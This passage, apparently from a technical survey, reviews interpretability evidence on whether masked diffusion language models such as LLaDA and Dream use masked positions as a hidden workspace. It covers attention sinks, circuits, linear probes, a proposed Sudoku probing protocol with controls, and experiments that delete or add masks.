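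The mask token accounted for 36.6% of the sinks in LLaDA, 32.1% in Dream and 16.6% in MMaDA. Rulli and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, so an average pass had about 64 masks. With a 50-token prompt, masks would make up 36% of all positions on average. The shares for LLaDA and Dream may therefore reflect only how common masks are, and masks may be no more likely than other tokens to become sinks.

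Sinks can still make the mass very misleading. In some of LLaDA's deepest layers, Rulli and colleagues found heads in which the masked positions concentrate on one sink and the visible positions on another. If the sink for the masked positions is itself a mask, such a head has a mask-to-mask mass near 1. When the sampler fills that position, the mass drops towards 0, even if the head goes on attending to the same place. (The diffusion models also lost little accuracy when Rulli and colleagues blocked the largest sink in each head.)

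Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined how much sinks contribute to the positions that attend to them. A head adds to position $i$ the weighted sum $\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector the head computes from the hidden state at $j$. If $v_j$ is short, even a large weight adds little. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 others while the models worked on mathematics and programming problems. Value vectors averaged 2.36 in length at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. On average, the same attention weight therefore transferred about a third as much from a sink as from another position in LLaDA, and about two fifths as much in Dream.

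They then trained models with an extra token for absorbing surplus attention. Every position can attend to this token, but the token can attend only to itself, so it can't carry any information about the text. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model converted from Qwen2.5, adding the token raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from 35.2 to 48.9. At 1.5 billion parameters the gain was smaller, from 59.5 to 61.3, and scores on a few other benchmarks fell slightly. The models learned to place a significant part of their attention on the empty token. Some of the attention that standard models give to ordinary positions, including masks, is probably also surplus.

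### Floating attention

*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that many sinks are masks. Dai and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream with the autoregressive models Llama and Qwen, mostly on questions with retrieved documents. In the autoregressive models, the first token received a very large share of attention in nearly every layer. The diffusion models spread their attention over several weaker anchors, which shifted between layers and denoising steps. Dai and colleagues call this "attention floating". On one question, the anchor in LLaDA's first layer moved from about position 17 to position 34 after step 14 and to position 46 after step 26.

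Only 2.1% of Dai and colleagues' floating tokens were masks, while 61.1% were line breaks and 28.7% were end-of-text tokens. In Rulli and colleagues' count of sinks, 36.6% were masks. The difference probably has more to do with the measurements than with the models. When a prompt contains ten documents, masks are a tiny share of the sequence. If the prompt had 1,500 tokens and the answer began as 32 masks, about 2% of the positions would be masks at the first step. Dai and colleagues also averaged over all heads before looking for anchors, whereas Rulli and colleagues examined each head. A mask that receives 90% of the attention in one head out of 32, and almost none in the others, averages less than 3% and could easily fall below the threshold.

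Dai and colleagues also scored attention heads by how often they gave high attention to the words in the prompt that contained the answer. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers, so on these tasks much of the attention in the later layers goes to visible text. This is unsurprising, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model has little need to compute anything at other masked positions.

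### Weighting, separating heads and following paths

Weighting attention by the vector it transfers corrects for the short value vectors at sinks. For one head, the size of the contribution from $j$ to $i$ is

$$T_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert,$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into an update to the hidden state. Suppose a target gives 60% of its attention to masked positions, all of them sinks, and 40% to visible positions that are not. With LLaDA's average lengths, and ignoring $W_O$, the contributions are $0.6\times2.36\approx1.4$ and $0.4\times7.60\approx3.0$. The masked positions' share falls from 60% to 32%.

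A long vector may carry no information about the input. If a sink transfers the same vector on every input, it adds only a constant, and subtracting the average vector over many inputs would remove that constant. A short vector can still matter a great deal if later blocks are sensitive to its direction, so a low weighted share doesn't rule out a workspace.

Attention must be measured separately for each head because an average can hide specialisation. If one head gives all its attention to masked positions and another gives none, their average at $t=0.5$ equals the chance level, even though the first head may be passing intermediate results to the target.

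Attention weights from one layer also miss indirect routes. Dai and colleagues trace these by combining the attention weights of all layers. They treat each layer as half attention and half the position's existing hidden state, then multiply the layers together. Leaving out a renormalisation, the calculation is

$$\tilde W^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 W^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\tilde W^{(L)}\cdots\tilde W^{(1)},$$

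where $W^{(\ell)}$ contains the head-averaged weights at layer $\ell$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R_{ij}$ estimates how much position $i$ draws on position $j$ over the whole pass.

In one example of a two-layer network, the target never attends to a certain masked position. A visible comma gives 40% of its attention to that position in the first layer, and the target gives 50% of its attention to the comma in the second. The direct measure is zero, but the path through the comma has a strength of $0.25\times0.20=0.05$.

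When Dai and colleagues moved the document containing the answer, the strongest flow in LLaDA moved with it, while in Llama it stayed on the first token. Their flow map groups positions into the question, the documents and the answer. A test for a workspace would need to group positions by whether they are masked, and to isolate the route from a visible clue through another masked position to the target. One could estimate the direct part of that route by setting the attention weights between different masked positions to zero in the calculation and measuring how much of the clue's flow disappears. This method would still ignore value vectors and feed-forward sublayers, and it would change only the estimate, not the model's prediction.

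### A copying circuit that doesn't need other masks

Circuit studies identify the heads behind a behaviour and disable them. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, did this for induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the same context and copies the token that appeared there. They trained small masked diffusion models with one to three layers, 16 heads per layer and no feed-forward sublayers, along with matching autoregressive models. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. The model had to restore masked tokens in one copy while the other copy was fully visible. They scored it by how much the log-probability of the right token rose compared with a sequence without the repetition.

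Models with one layer scored near zero. Models with two or three layers learned the task, and copied equally well from earlier and later text. The mechanism has two stages:

1. In the first layer, one head reads the token to the left of each position and another reads the token to the right. This happens at the mask and at the matching place in the other copy.
2. In the second layer, four or five heads compare this information about neighbours. They attend from the mask to the visible token whose neighbours match, and raise the probability of that token.

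In the six models that Catruna and Radoi analysed in detail, scores for copying from earlier text ranged from 3.5 to 4.7 nats. A gain of 4 nats makes the correct token about 55 times as probable. Replacing the output of the main left-neighbour head with its average on control sequences lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and replacing the right-neighbour head's output in the same way lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. The copying heads gave 25% to 70% of their attention to the correct source, against about 3% for the next-highest head. Averaging over all 16 heads would have hidden most of this difference because, for example, four heads at 35% and twelve at 3% average only 11%.

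This circuit does more than a one-step lookup, but it doesn't use other masked positions. All masks share one embedding, so the model has to gather the neighbouring tokens into the target's hidden state before it can search for a match. That step is own-position computation. The hidden state at the visible source position also stores an intermediate result, the identity of the tokens next to it. The circuit therefore combines own-position computation with a small workspace made of visible positions. The diffusion model's advantage came from seeing text on both sides. With two layers, it scored 4.39 when neighbours on both sides were visible, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive model, but only 2.23 when just the left neighbours were visible.

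When Catruna and Radoi masked the nearby tokens, the score fell to about 0.5. In principle, a masked neighbour could recover its own token by induction and pass it to the target, but these networks are too shallow for that. With the method they learned, the neighbour needs two layers to recover its token, and the target needs a third to read that token and a fourth to search for the match. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a deeper model would use its masked neighbours this way.

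Distant masks do affect how certain the same models are in their predictions. With the nearby text fixed, adding masks far away raised the entropy of the predictions by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. Catruna and Radoi found that after the first layer, the hidden state at a single position already encodes what fraction of the whole sequence is masked. Copying this signal from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one moved the uncertainty, on average, about 40% of the way to its level in the heavily masked run. An equally large change in a random direction had little effect.

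A head can estimate the fraction of positions that are masked by averaging over all positions, because every mask contributes the same vector in the first layer. Attention to masks can thus affect a prediction without transferring any intermediate result about the missing words, and even the transfer-weighted measure would count this attention.

### Circuits after conversion from autoregressive models

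Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied much larger networks in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, two autoregressive models with about 7 billion parameters each, to Dream and DiffuLLaMA, the diffusion models that other groups had made by training those two further. For each task, they changed the part of the prompt that determines the answer and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between heads and feed-forward sublayers contributed to the change in output. They kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each model and calculated their average depth, weighted by strength.

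| Task | Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5 → Dream, average layer | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 1 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a later year | 2 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 3 or 4 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown | 12 or 13 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

On Countdown, the important connections moved from the middle of the network to its first layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream shared only about 16 of their 1,000 connections on this task (an overlap of 0.008), compared with about 320 on the name task. Setting the most important early components to zero cut the diffusion model's Countdown accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing an equal number of random or later components left it at 89.4%.

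Kong and colleagues attribute the shift to earlier layers to the need to satisfy constraints across the whole sequence. Early computation would suit a workspace, because it leaves many layers in which a target can use results from other positions. The shift also grows with the number of blanks. The name task has only one blank, so the target has no other masked position to read, and the diffusion models show no shift on that task. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the size of the shift isn't stable. When Kong and colleagues ran Dream on the gap-filling task with two or four denoising steps, the average depth was about layer 10.6, compared with 3.8 in their main result.

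The method also can't show where in the sequence the computation happens. A connection in these circuits links one head or sublayer to another and combines its effects at all positions. An important early head could be computing a result at another blank, collecting information at the target, or combining the numbers in the visible prompt. Zeroing the head disables it in all three places.

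## Reading intermediate results from hidden states with probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover a given fact, such as the digit in a certain cell, from the hidden state at one position and layer. Unlike Kong and colleagues' circuits, it reads one hidden state at a time. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains the fact, though the model may not use it.

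### Linear probes and early exit

For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe computes

$$P(\text{fact}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on examples with known answers and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state extends along it. Researchers usually keep probes linear so that the probe can do little computation itself. A large neural network trained on the hidden states could learn to solve Sudoku from copies of the clues, and its success would reveal little about the model.

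The early-exit method, also called the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation $\mathcal N$ and output layer $W_{\text{out}}$ to the hidden state at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal N(h_i^{(\ell)})\right).$$

Early exit gives the prediction the model would make at position $i$ if it stopped after a given layer. Training fits the output layer only to final-layer states. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, warns that readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated, and treats them as a sign of what can be decoded rather than as direct causal evidence. Early exit also reduces each state to a ranking of tokens. For example, it can show that a cell's state predicts a 2, but not that the same state records an 8 three cells away.

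### What counts as evidence at a masked position

A probe at a masked position can detect only the position's place in the sequence and information the network has computed or copied there, whereas a probe at a visible position may succeed just because the token is part of the input.

Even so, finding a masked position's own token in its hidden state is weak evidence of an intermediate result, because the loss trains the model to predict that token. The same is true of facts that follow from the token, such as its part of speech. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) probed for this kind of information in LLaDA-8B-Base as the model filled in short Wikipedia passages with 40% of their tokens masked. From last-layer states at the first of 32 steps, linear probes identified the missing token's part of speech 57.9% of the time and the token itself 13.4%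 of the time. By the last step, these figures were 60.2% and 15.5%.

The low score for the token shows that a probe can fail even when the hidden states contain the information. The model's output layer predicts from these same last-layer states, so they contain everything the model has computed about the token. Lu's probe had to choose among about 3,400 tokens, and a third of the test cases involved tokens missing from its training data.

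A probe would give stronger evidence if it recovered information that the position's own loss doesn't train it to predict. In Sudoku, this might be the digit in another blank cell, or a list of the digits that the clues exclude. In arithmetic, it might be an intermediate sum, read from the hidden state at the position where the final answer will go. Finding a latent token's digit in the target position's hidden state would be better evidence of workspace use than finding it at the latent token.

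The fact must also provide information beyond the position's own prediction. In the 4×4 Sudoku, the top row is missing only a 1 and a 2. If the first cell's state represents a 1, the second cell must be a 2, so reading that 2 from the first cell's state is not evidence of further computation.

### Early exit in LLaDA and Dream

Zhong and colleagues had LLaDA-8B-Instruct write 128 tokens, in blocks of 32, over 64 steps for each of their ten GSM8K problems. A position's hidden states at adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.930, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The researchers take this as a sign that the network refines its states gradually.

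High similarity is expected because each transformer block adds an update to the existing state instead of replacing it. The state can still change substantially, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.93 differ by about 37% of that length. The average also includes visible positions, so we can infer little from it about the computation at masked ones.

Early-exit predictions matched the final text more often at deeper layers, and the later layers corrected more predictions than they spoiled. The final text includes the model's own mistakes, so these readings measure how early the model's prediction settled, whether or not it was correct. They also leave out masks beyond the current 32-token block, which are good candidates for a workspace because they stay unfilled longest.

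When Zhong and colleagues removed one transformer block at a time, accuracy averaged 60.9%, against a baseline of 70%. The model solved three of the ten problems with blocks 15 to 18 removed, one with the last four blocks removed, and none with the first four removed. The baseline of seven correct out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the sample is too small to rank the middle blocks against the last ones. Removing a block, like zeroing a head, affects every position, so even a much larger test couldn't show which positions do the computation.

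He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested both LLaDA and Dream on a far larger sample of 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions. They masked every digit of the final answer and 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits of the working, then ran the network once. For each digit of the answer, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, gave the same early-exit prediction.

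Predictions that stayed the same over more of the final layers were more often right, even at similar final confidence. Among Dream's predictions with a final confidence between 60% and 90%, the error rate ranged from 14.2% to 46.4% when only the last two layers agreed, depending on how far the token's probability had fallen from its peak. When nine or more layers agreed, it ranged from 1.8% to 6.9%. Stability is thus a useful sign of reliability, but it doesn't show how the network computed the answer. Dream has 28 transformer blocks, so a prediction that is stable over the last nine layers could still depend on many blocks of earlier computation, at its own position or elsewhere.

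Another result from He, Liu and colleagues bears more directly on whether the model uses masked positions as a workspace. For each problem and number of masked digits, they compared the five masking patterns that left the model least uncertain about the masked working with the five that left it most uncertain. The error rate on the final answer was 17.3 to 29.9 percentage points higher with the uncertain patterns. This gap would appear if the model used intermediate results at the masked positions to compute the answer, because uncertain results would lead to worse answers. But even if the model didn't use those results, the gap could appear because some patterns hide more informative digits than others, which would make both the working and the answer harder to predict from the visible text.

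### Predicting whether the output will be correct

No single masked token's loss measures whether the whole output will be correct. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, a student workshop paper, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the output would be correct from the hidden states of LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct. The tasks were writing JSON, solving GSM8K problems, writing short Python programs and answering multiple-choice science questions, with between 257 and 1,319 examples each.

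Both models generated in 128 steps, numbered 0 to 127. Chiu and Liu saved the hidden states from every layer at seven of these steps. They divided the output into four equal regions, averaged the states within each, and reduced every average to 64 numbers before training the probe. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

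| Task | Qwen2.5, end of prompt | LLaDA, step 0 | LLaDA, best | Dream, step 0 | Dream, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Python | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Science questions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

At step 0 the whole output is masked, so the probes read only what the network had computed from the prompt. The first column gives the AUC of a probe that predicts the diffusion models' success from the hidden states of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. This probe did about as well as the probes that used the diffusion models' own hidden states, except on JSON, where it was slightly worse. Chiu and Liu conclude that the early signal largely reflects how hard the prompt is. They also used the step-1 probe to choose the most promising of five random seeds on the JSON task, which gave no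 improvement.

The AUC rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 during generation on the three tasks other than JSON. By then, many of the averaged states belonged to filled positions, so the probe could be detecting mistakes in the visible text. The Qwen probe read only the end of the prompt, before Qwen had generated any text, so an autoregressive model probed halfway through its answer might show the same rise. Chiu and Liu acknowledge that they can't attribute the gain to diffusion specifically.

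The best layers were usually 22 to 28 in LLaDA and 15 to 25 in Dream. On JSON, Dream's best layer moved down to between 4 and 7 from step 32 onwards.

The study's controls are a good starting point for a workspace probe. With shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.58, slightly above 0.5 because Chiu and Liu took the best result over many layers and regions. Output length was a more serious concern, since probes could usually predict it more easily than correctness. After Chiu and Liu matched correct and incorrect outputs for length, the AUC for correctness fell by at most 0.09. The hidden-state probe also beat a classifier based on length and formatting in seven of eight comparisons. The controls don't include an untrained network, and the probes never separate masked positions from filled ones.

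### From reading to use in a Sudoku-solving transformer

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) goes further by testing whether a network uses the information that probes read from it. The network is an eight-layer autoregressive transformer that generates a Sudoku solution as a left-to-right sequence of tokens. Each placement is a single token that names a cell and its digit, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. The input lists the clues and ends with a marker. The model then generates placements in an order it determines, with extra tokens for starting and abandoning a guess. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles.

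They trained three sets of linear probes on the hidden state at the end-of-clues marker:

- Probes for the digit in each cell reached about 80% accuracy.
- Probes for whether a digit is still a candidate in a cell recovered the full candidate list perfectly in layers 4 to 6.
- Probes for whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box were also perfect in the middle layers.

A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not already appear in the cell's row, column or box. The network's representation of candidates seems to reflect this row, column and box structure. For a given digit, the candidate probes for two cells in the same row and box had similar directions, while those for two cells that shared no row, column or box were nearly perpendicular.

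To test use, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards together with the boards that follow the next placement. For a digit about to go into a cell, they edited the current hidden state $h$ along the probe directions for that cell's row, column and box:

$$h'=h+\sum_{S\in\{\text{row, column, box}\}}\left(\hat w_S\cdot h_{\text{next}}-\hat w_S\cdot h\right)\hat w_S.$$

Here $\hat w_S$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, and $h_{\text{next}}$ is the hidden state after the placement. For each direction, the edit replaces the current state's component with the next state's component, as if the digit were already on the board. The rest of the state stays the same.

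Before the edit, the placement had an average logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of 16.8 and was the model's top choice. Editing at layer 4 lowered the logit by about 25 and changed the top choice in more than 99% of cases. In 73% of cases, the new choice was a legal placement on the original board, so the edit usually left the model able to find a legal placement.

The result at the earliest layer weakens the interpretation. The same edit there lowered the logit by 14 and changed the top choice in almost 99% of cases, although the cross-layer tests suggest that this representation forms only at layer 4. Part of the effect may therefore come from other information that the edit transfers. Testing equally large edits in random directions would help separate that part from the effect of the representation itself. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence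 for these directions depends on a single kind of edit.

They ran a better-controlled test on neurons in the last layer that respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they replaced the activity of one cell's neurons with their average activity. The probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's digit rose slightly. A workspace test could likewise change a result that one target depends on and check that an unrelated target on the same grid hardly changes.

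These results may not carry over to masked positions. The autoregressive model's next token can refer to any cell, so gathering the whole board into one hidden state helps it predict that token. A masked diffusion model has a position for every cell and predicts all the blanks at once, so each hidden state may need only the facts relevant to its own cell. The candidate lists also follow directly from the clues, so these probes didn't test deductions that depend on other blanks, where a workspace would be most useful.

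The difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses also matters outside puzzles. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of autoregressive models, distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from sites that causally affect the output. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested whether adding a probe's direction to the hidden states of diffusion models could steer their text towards a given sentiment, topic or style. In LLaDA, this raised an outside classifier's average confidence in the intended attribute only from 35.1% to 44.9%, while in Dream the increase was from 30.8% to 90.0%. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features, raised LLaDA's figure to 95.0% but made the text less fluent. A direction that is good for reading a fact may therefore be poor for changing it, so an edit with little effect doesn't show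 that the model ignores the fact.

### Controls for a workspace probe

A workspace probe needs at least four controls. The simplest is to train the same probe with *shuffled labels*. Each LLaDA hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly when it has only a few hundred examples. Accuracy on new examples should fall to chance, and any accuracy above chance shows how much picking the best layer inflates the score. If the probe reads one Sudoku cell's digit from the hidden state at another cell, the labels should be shuffled only among puzzles with the same digit in that other cell. Otherwise, shuffling would also destroy the trivial information that two cells in the same row hold different digits.

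*An untrained network* has the same architecture but random weights. Its attention still mixes the clues into every position, so a probe may find information there even though the network has learned nothing. This would matter in Kniazev and Fijalkow's format, where each clue token names a cell and its digit, because a plain average over the clue tokens contains some linear information about which digits a row has.

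*A probe on the visible tokens alone* shows what a classifier can work out without the network. For a 9×9 grid, its input would be 810 yes-or-no values, ten per cell for the nine digits and a blank. It should also receive the model's prediction for the cell whose state the main probe reads, since that prediction may reveal the answer. A powerful enough classifier could solve the puzzle from the clues, so if the probe on hidden states is linear, this one should be too.

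Finally, the researcher should test the probe on held-out puzzle types. A probe trained on cells with one candidate left could be tested on cells that are the only place in their row for a certain digit. If it fails there, it may have learned a side effect of one kind of deduction. Swapping the digits of a puzzle gives up to $9!=362{,}880$ versions, which should all go in either the training set or the test set.

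A drop in accuracy on new types doesn't always mean the information is missing. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their end-of-clues probes later in the solution, the share of exact matches fell towards zero, while the AUC stayed at about 1 in the middle layers. As the grid filled up, most digits appeared in most rows, columns and boxes, and the probes' fixed thresholds no longer suited the data.

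### A probing protocol for Sudoku

The protocol below looks for one blank cell's digit in the hidden state of another cell that needs it.

1. Train a masked diffusion model on grids with the clues in place and no separate copy of the puzzle. Give it new puzzles, run one pass on each before filling any cells, and save the hidden states after every transformer block.
2. Choose a target cell $A$ and another blank cell $B$ in the same row, column or box. Run a simple solver on the puzzle twice, the second time without allowing it to fill $B$. If it can fill $A$ only in the first run, $A$ needs $B$ under the solver's rules.
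3. Choose a comparison cell $C$ that the solver fills in the same round as $B$ and that shares the same kind of unit with $A$, but that $A$ doesn't need.
4. At $A$, train one linear probe per layer for the digit in $B$ and another for the digit in $C$. Train the control probes on the same puzzles, and test everything on held-out types.

The main result is the difference

$$R(\ell)=\left[a_B(\ell)-b_B(\ell)\right]-\left[a_C(\ell)-b_C(\ell)\right],$$

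where $a$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $b$ is the best accuracy among the controls. Suppose the probe for $B$ reaches 60% against 35% for its best control, and the probe for $C$ reaches 42% against 34%. Then $R$ is 17 points, and the state at $A$ contains more about the cell it needs than about a similar cell it doesn't need. With 1,280 test puzzles, the number Kniazev and Fijalkow used, each accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the four accuracies were independent, $R$ would have a standard error of about 2.8.

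A positive $R$ could still come from own-position computation, because $A$ may compute $B$'s digit from the clues. As in the looping test, the first block provides a baseline, since any information about $B$ in $A$'s state at the end of that block must come from the clues. The order in which the digit becomes readable in later layers is also evidence. If it becomes readable at $B$ after block 3 and at $A$ after block 4, the timing fits a transfer, but if it appears at $A$ first, $A$ probably didn't get it from $B$. Running the same probes on a semi-independent model, whose masked positions can't read each other, would show how well $A$ can recover $B$'s digit without a transfer.

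A second test uses the order in which candidates are excluded. Suppose the clues leave 1, 6 and 8 open at $A$, the answer is 6, and $B$ is 8. The loss trains the model to eventually reject both 1 and 8 at $A$, but doesn't determine which it rejects first. If a probe finds that 8 is excluded while 1 is still open, and the order reverses in puzzles where $B$ is 1, then the state at $A$ reflects the deduction through $B$.

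A positive result would also show which layer to intervene at. Using activation patching, the researcher could replace $B$'s hidden state just before that layer with one from a puzzle where $B$ holds a different digit, then check whether the prediction at $A$ changes accordingly.

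## Changing or removing masked positions in trained models

Reading one cell's digit from another cell's hidden state with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that digit, because the same clues determine both cells. Changing a clue changes both the second cell's state and the prediction for the first, even if neither depends on the other. An intervention can test for dependence by changing only the second cell's state, with the clues held fixed. If the prediction for the first cell then changes, it must depend on that state, directly or through other positions.

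*Where's the Plan?* illustrates this with autoregressive models writing rhyming couplets. Probes detected information about upcoming words in the hidden states, and activation patching tested which positions influenced the output. Around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word of a line to the line break after it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the output, but patching the line break had little effect.

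### Four interventions and their side effects

Researchers can delete masked positions in a trained model, add more, block attention to them, or replace their hidden states. These interventions leave the trained weights unchanged, whereas He et al. compared separately trained networks with and without mask-to-mask attention. But each intervention creates conditions that were rare or absent in training.

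| Intervention | What changes | What may be unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting masks | The target has fewer masked positions to read | Gaps in the position numbers, or too little room for the answer |
| Adding masks | The target has more masked positions to read | A long visible text followed by an unbroken run of masks |
| Blocking attention | The target can't read the chosen positions | Extra attention on the positions that remain |
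| Activation patching | The chosen positions hold states from another input | Hidden states that conflict with the visible text |

A drop in accuracy after any of these changes could therefore mean either that the model lost information it was using or that the unfamiliar input disrupted it. The main advantage of activation patching is that it can shift the model from one particular answer to another, which is much harder to explain as disruption.

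The choice of replacement state also matters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four replacements for an activation: zeros, an average over many inputs, the activation from a noisy version of the input, and the activation from one other example. Zeros may be far from anything the network normally produces, and an average may not match any real input, but an activation from another example is at least a state the network computed.

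### Deleting distant masks

When a model writes its answer in blocks, it also processes the suffix, which is all the masks after the current block. *DPad* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deleted most of the suffix in trained models to make them faster.

They call the suffix a scratchpad because information can pass through it from one layer to the next. Let $P$ be the text before the current block, $C$ the current block and $S$ the suffix. At layer $n$, attention gives the suffix positions

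$$H_S^{(n)}=A_{SP}^{(n)}V_P^{(n)}+A_{SC}^{(n)}V_C^{(n)}+A_{SS}^{(n)}V_S^{(n)},$$

where $A_{SP}$ contains the attention weights from the suffix to the earlier text, $V_P$ contains the value vectors there, and the other terms follow the same pattern. At layer $n+1$, the current block can attend to the suffix and read what it collected. Workspace use would take this route, but a standard model has such a route through any position, so its existence doesn't show that anything useful passes through it.

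Chen and colleagues also measured attention in the last layer of LLaDA-1.5 on 100 GSM8K examples. Attention from the current block to the suffix was one to two orders of magnitude lower than to the block itself or the earlier text. It fell with distance, except for sharp spikes at a few distant masks. Deleting the ten largest spikes beyond the first 128 suffix positions had little effect on accuracy, and attention moved to neighbouring masks, for example from distance 362 to 359.

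They conclude that the suffix is a flexible memory in which the exact position of stored information doesn't matter. Surplus attention is at least as plausible an explanation. All masks start from the same embedding, so neighbouring masks may well have similar hidden states. A head with surplus attention could switch from one mask to the next even if neither held useful information.

DPad deletes masks before the network runs, based only on their distance from the current block. It keeps a mask at distance $d$ with probability

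$$P(d)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{kd}{W}\right)^2\right],\qquad 0<d\le W,$$

and deletes everything beyond the window $W$. The constant $a$ sets how many masks it keeps overall, and $k$ sets how quickly the probability falls. With $W=256$ and $k=3$, a mask 128 positions away is about a third as likely to remain as one right after the block, and a mask 256 positions away about 1% as likely. The remaining masks keep their original position numbers, and DPad makes a new selection for each block.

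The table shows percent accuracy with the full suffix and with DPad, then the speedup per answer. MATH is another set of mathematics problems, and in HumanEval and MBPP the model writes short Python programs.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 78.4 → 78.5 (1.50×) | 33.6 → 33.4 (1.18×) | 43.9 → 47.6 (1.26×) | 15.0 → 40.4 (3.91×) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 80.6 → 80.1 (1.51×) | 33.5 → 34.1 (1.22×) | 40.9 → 44.5 (3.01×) | 38.2 → 39.8 (4.17×) |
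| Dream-Base | 75.1 → 75.3 (2.17×) | 34.1 → 34.1 (1.26×) | 51.2 → 51.2 (3.47×) | 52.4 → 52.6 (1.19×) |

Accuracy never fell by more than half a point, although Chen and colleagues tuned DPad's settings on small subsets of the same benchmarks. The speedups include the effect of stopping once the model writes an end-of-sequence token, which the standard procedure doesn't do. When LLaDA-1.5 was allowed up to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K, DPad was 20.3 times as fast as the standard procedure but only 4.8 times as fast as a version that also stopped early.

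Deleting masks sometimes helped considerably. It raised LLaDA-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 37.4% to 63.8%, counting only correct answers that also followed the format of the examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that distant masks distract the model from those examples.

In one test, with room for 2,048 tokens, DPad instead lowered Dream's HumanEval score by 7.32 points, or 12 of the 164 problems. Combining DPad with a sampler that fills every position above a confidence threshold removed most of the loss, so the distant masks probably didn't hold anything essential.

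These results are good evidence that the models don't need distant masks as a workspace on these benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about nearby masks, because DPad typically removes only about 62.5% of the masks inside its window. For example, when decoding the first 32-token block of a 512-token answer, a window of 256 would leave about 96 of the 480 suffix masks, and the target position could also attend to up to 31 other masks in its own block.

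Nearby masks seem to matter. Chen and colleagues varied the number of masks they kept in LLaDA-1.5, and accuracy on GSM8K consistently improved as they kept more of the first 64 to 128 masks after the current block. These masks may contain early predictions of the next words, which the current block can use. Another possible explanation is that a gap right after the block disrupts the model more than a gap 300 tokens away.

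The benchmarks are also a weak test of a hidden workspace, because the models write their working into the text on the mathematics problems. Deletion tests whether a model *needs* a position, but a model can use a position without needing it. If two masks hold the same result, the model may use both and still work when either one is deleted. This redundancy is plausible in the unwritten part of an essay, where no mask has a fixed role, but less likely in Sudoku, where each mask represents a particular cell.

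### Adding masks

In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that extra masks made LLaDA worse at combining information from across the prompt. They had expected the extra masks to help. Adding masks might improve a model's predictions if masks gave it useful working space.

Piskorz and colleagues used tasks that require the model to infer a rule from examples. For instance, a prompt might show several lists of three words, each followed by the letter of the adjective, and the model would have to choose the adjective from a new list. Each prompt mixed 10 relevant examples with 40 that followed a different rule, about numbers. They tested 16 combinations of tasks, with 1,000 questions each. The answer was always one token, so it needed only one mask. They appended extra masks after that one, ran the network once, and scored only the first mask.

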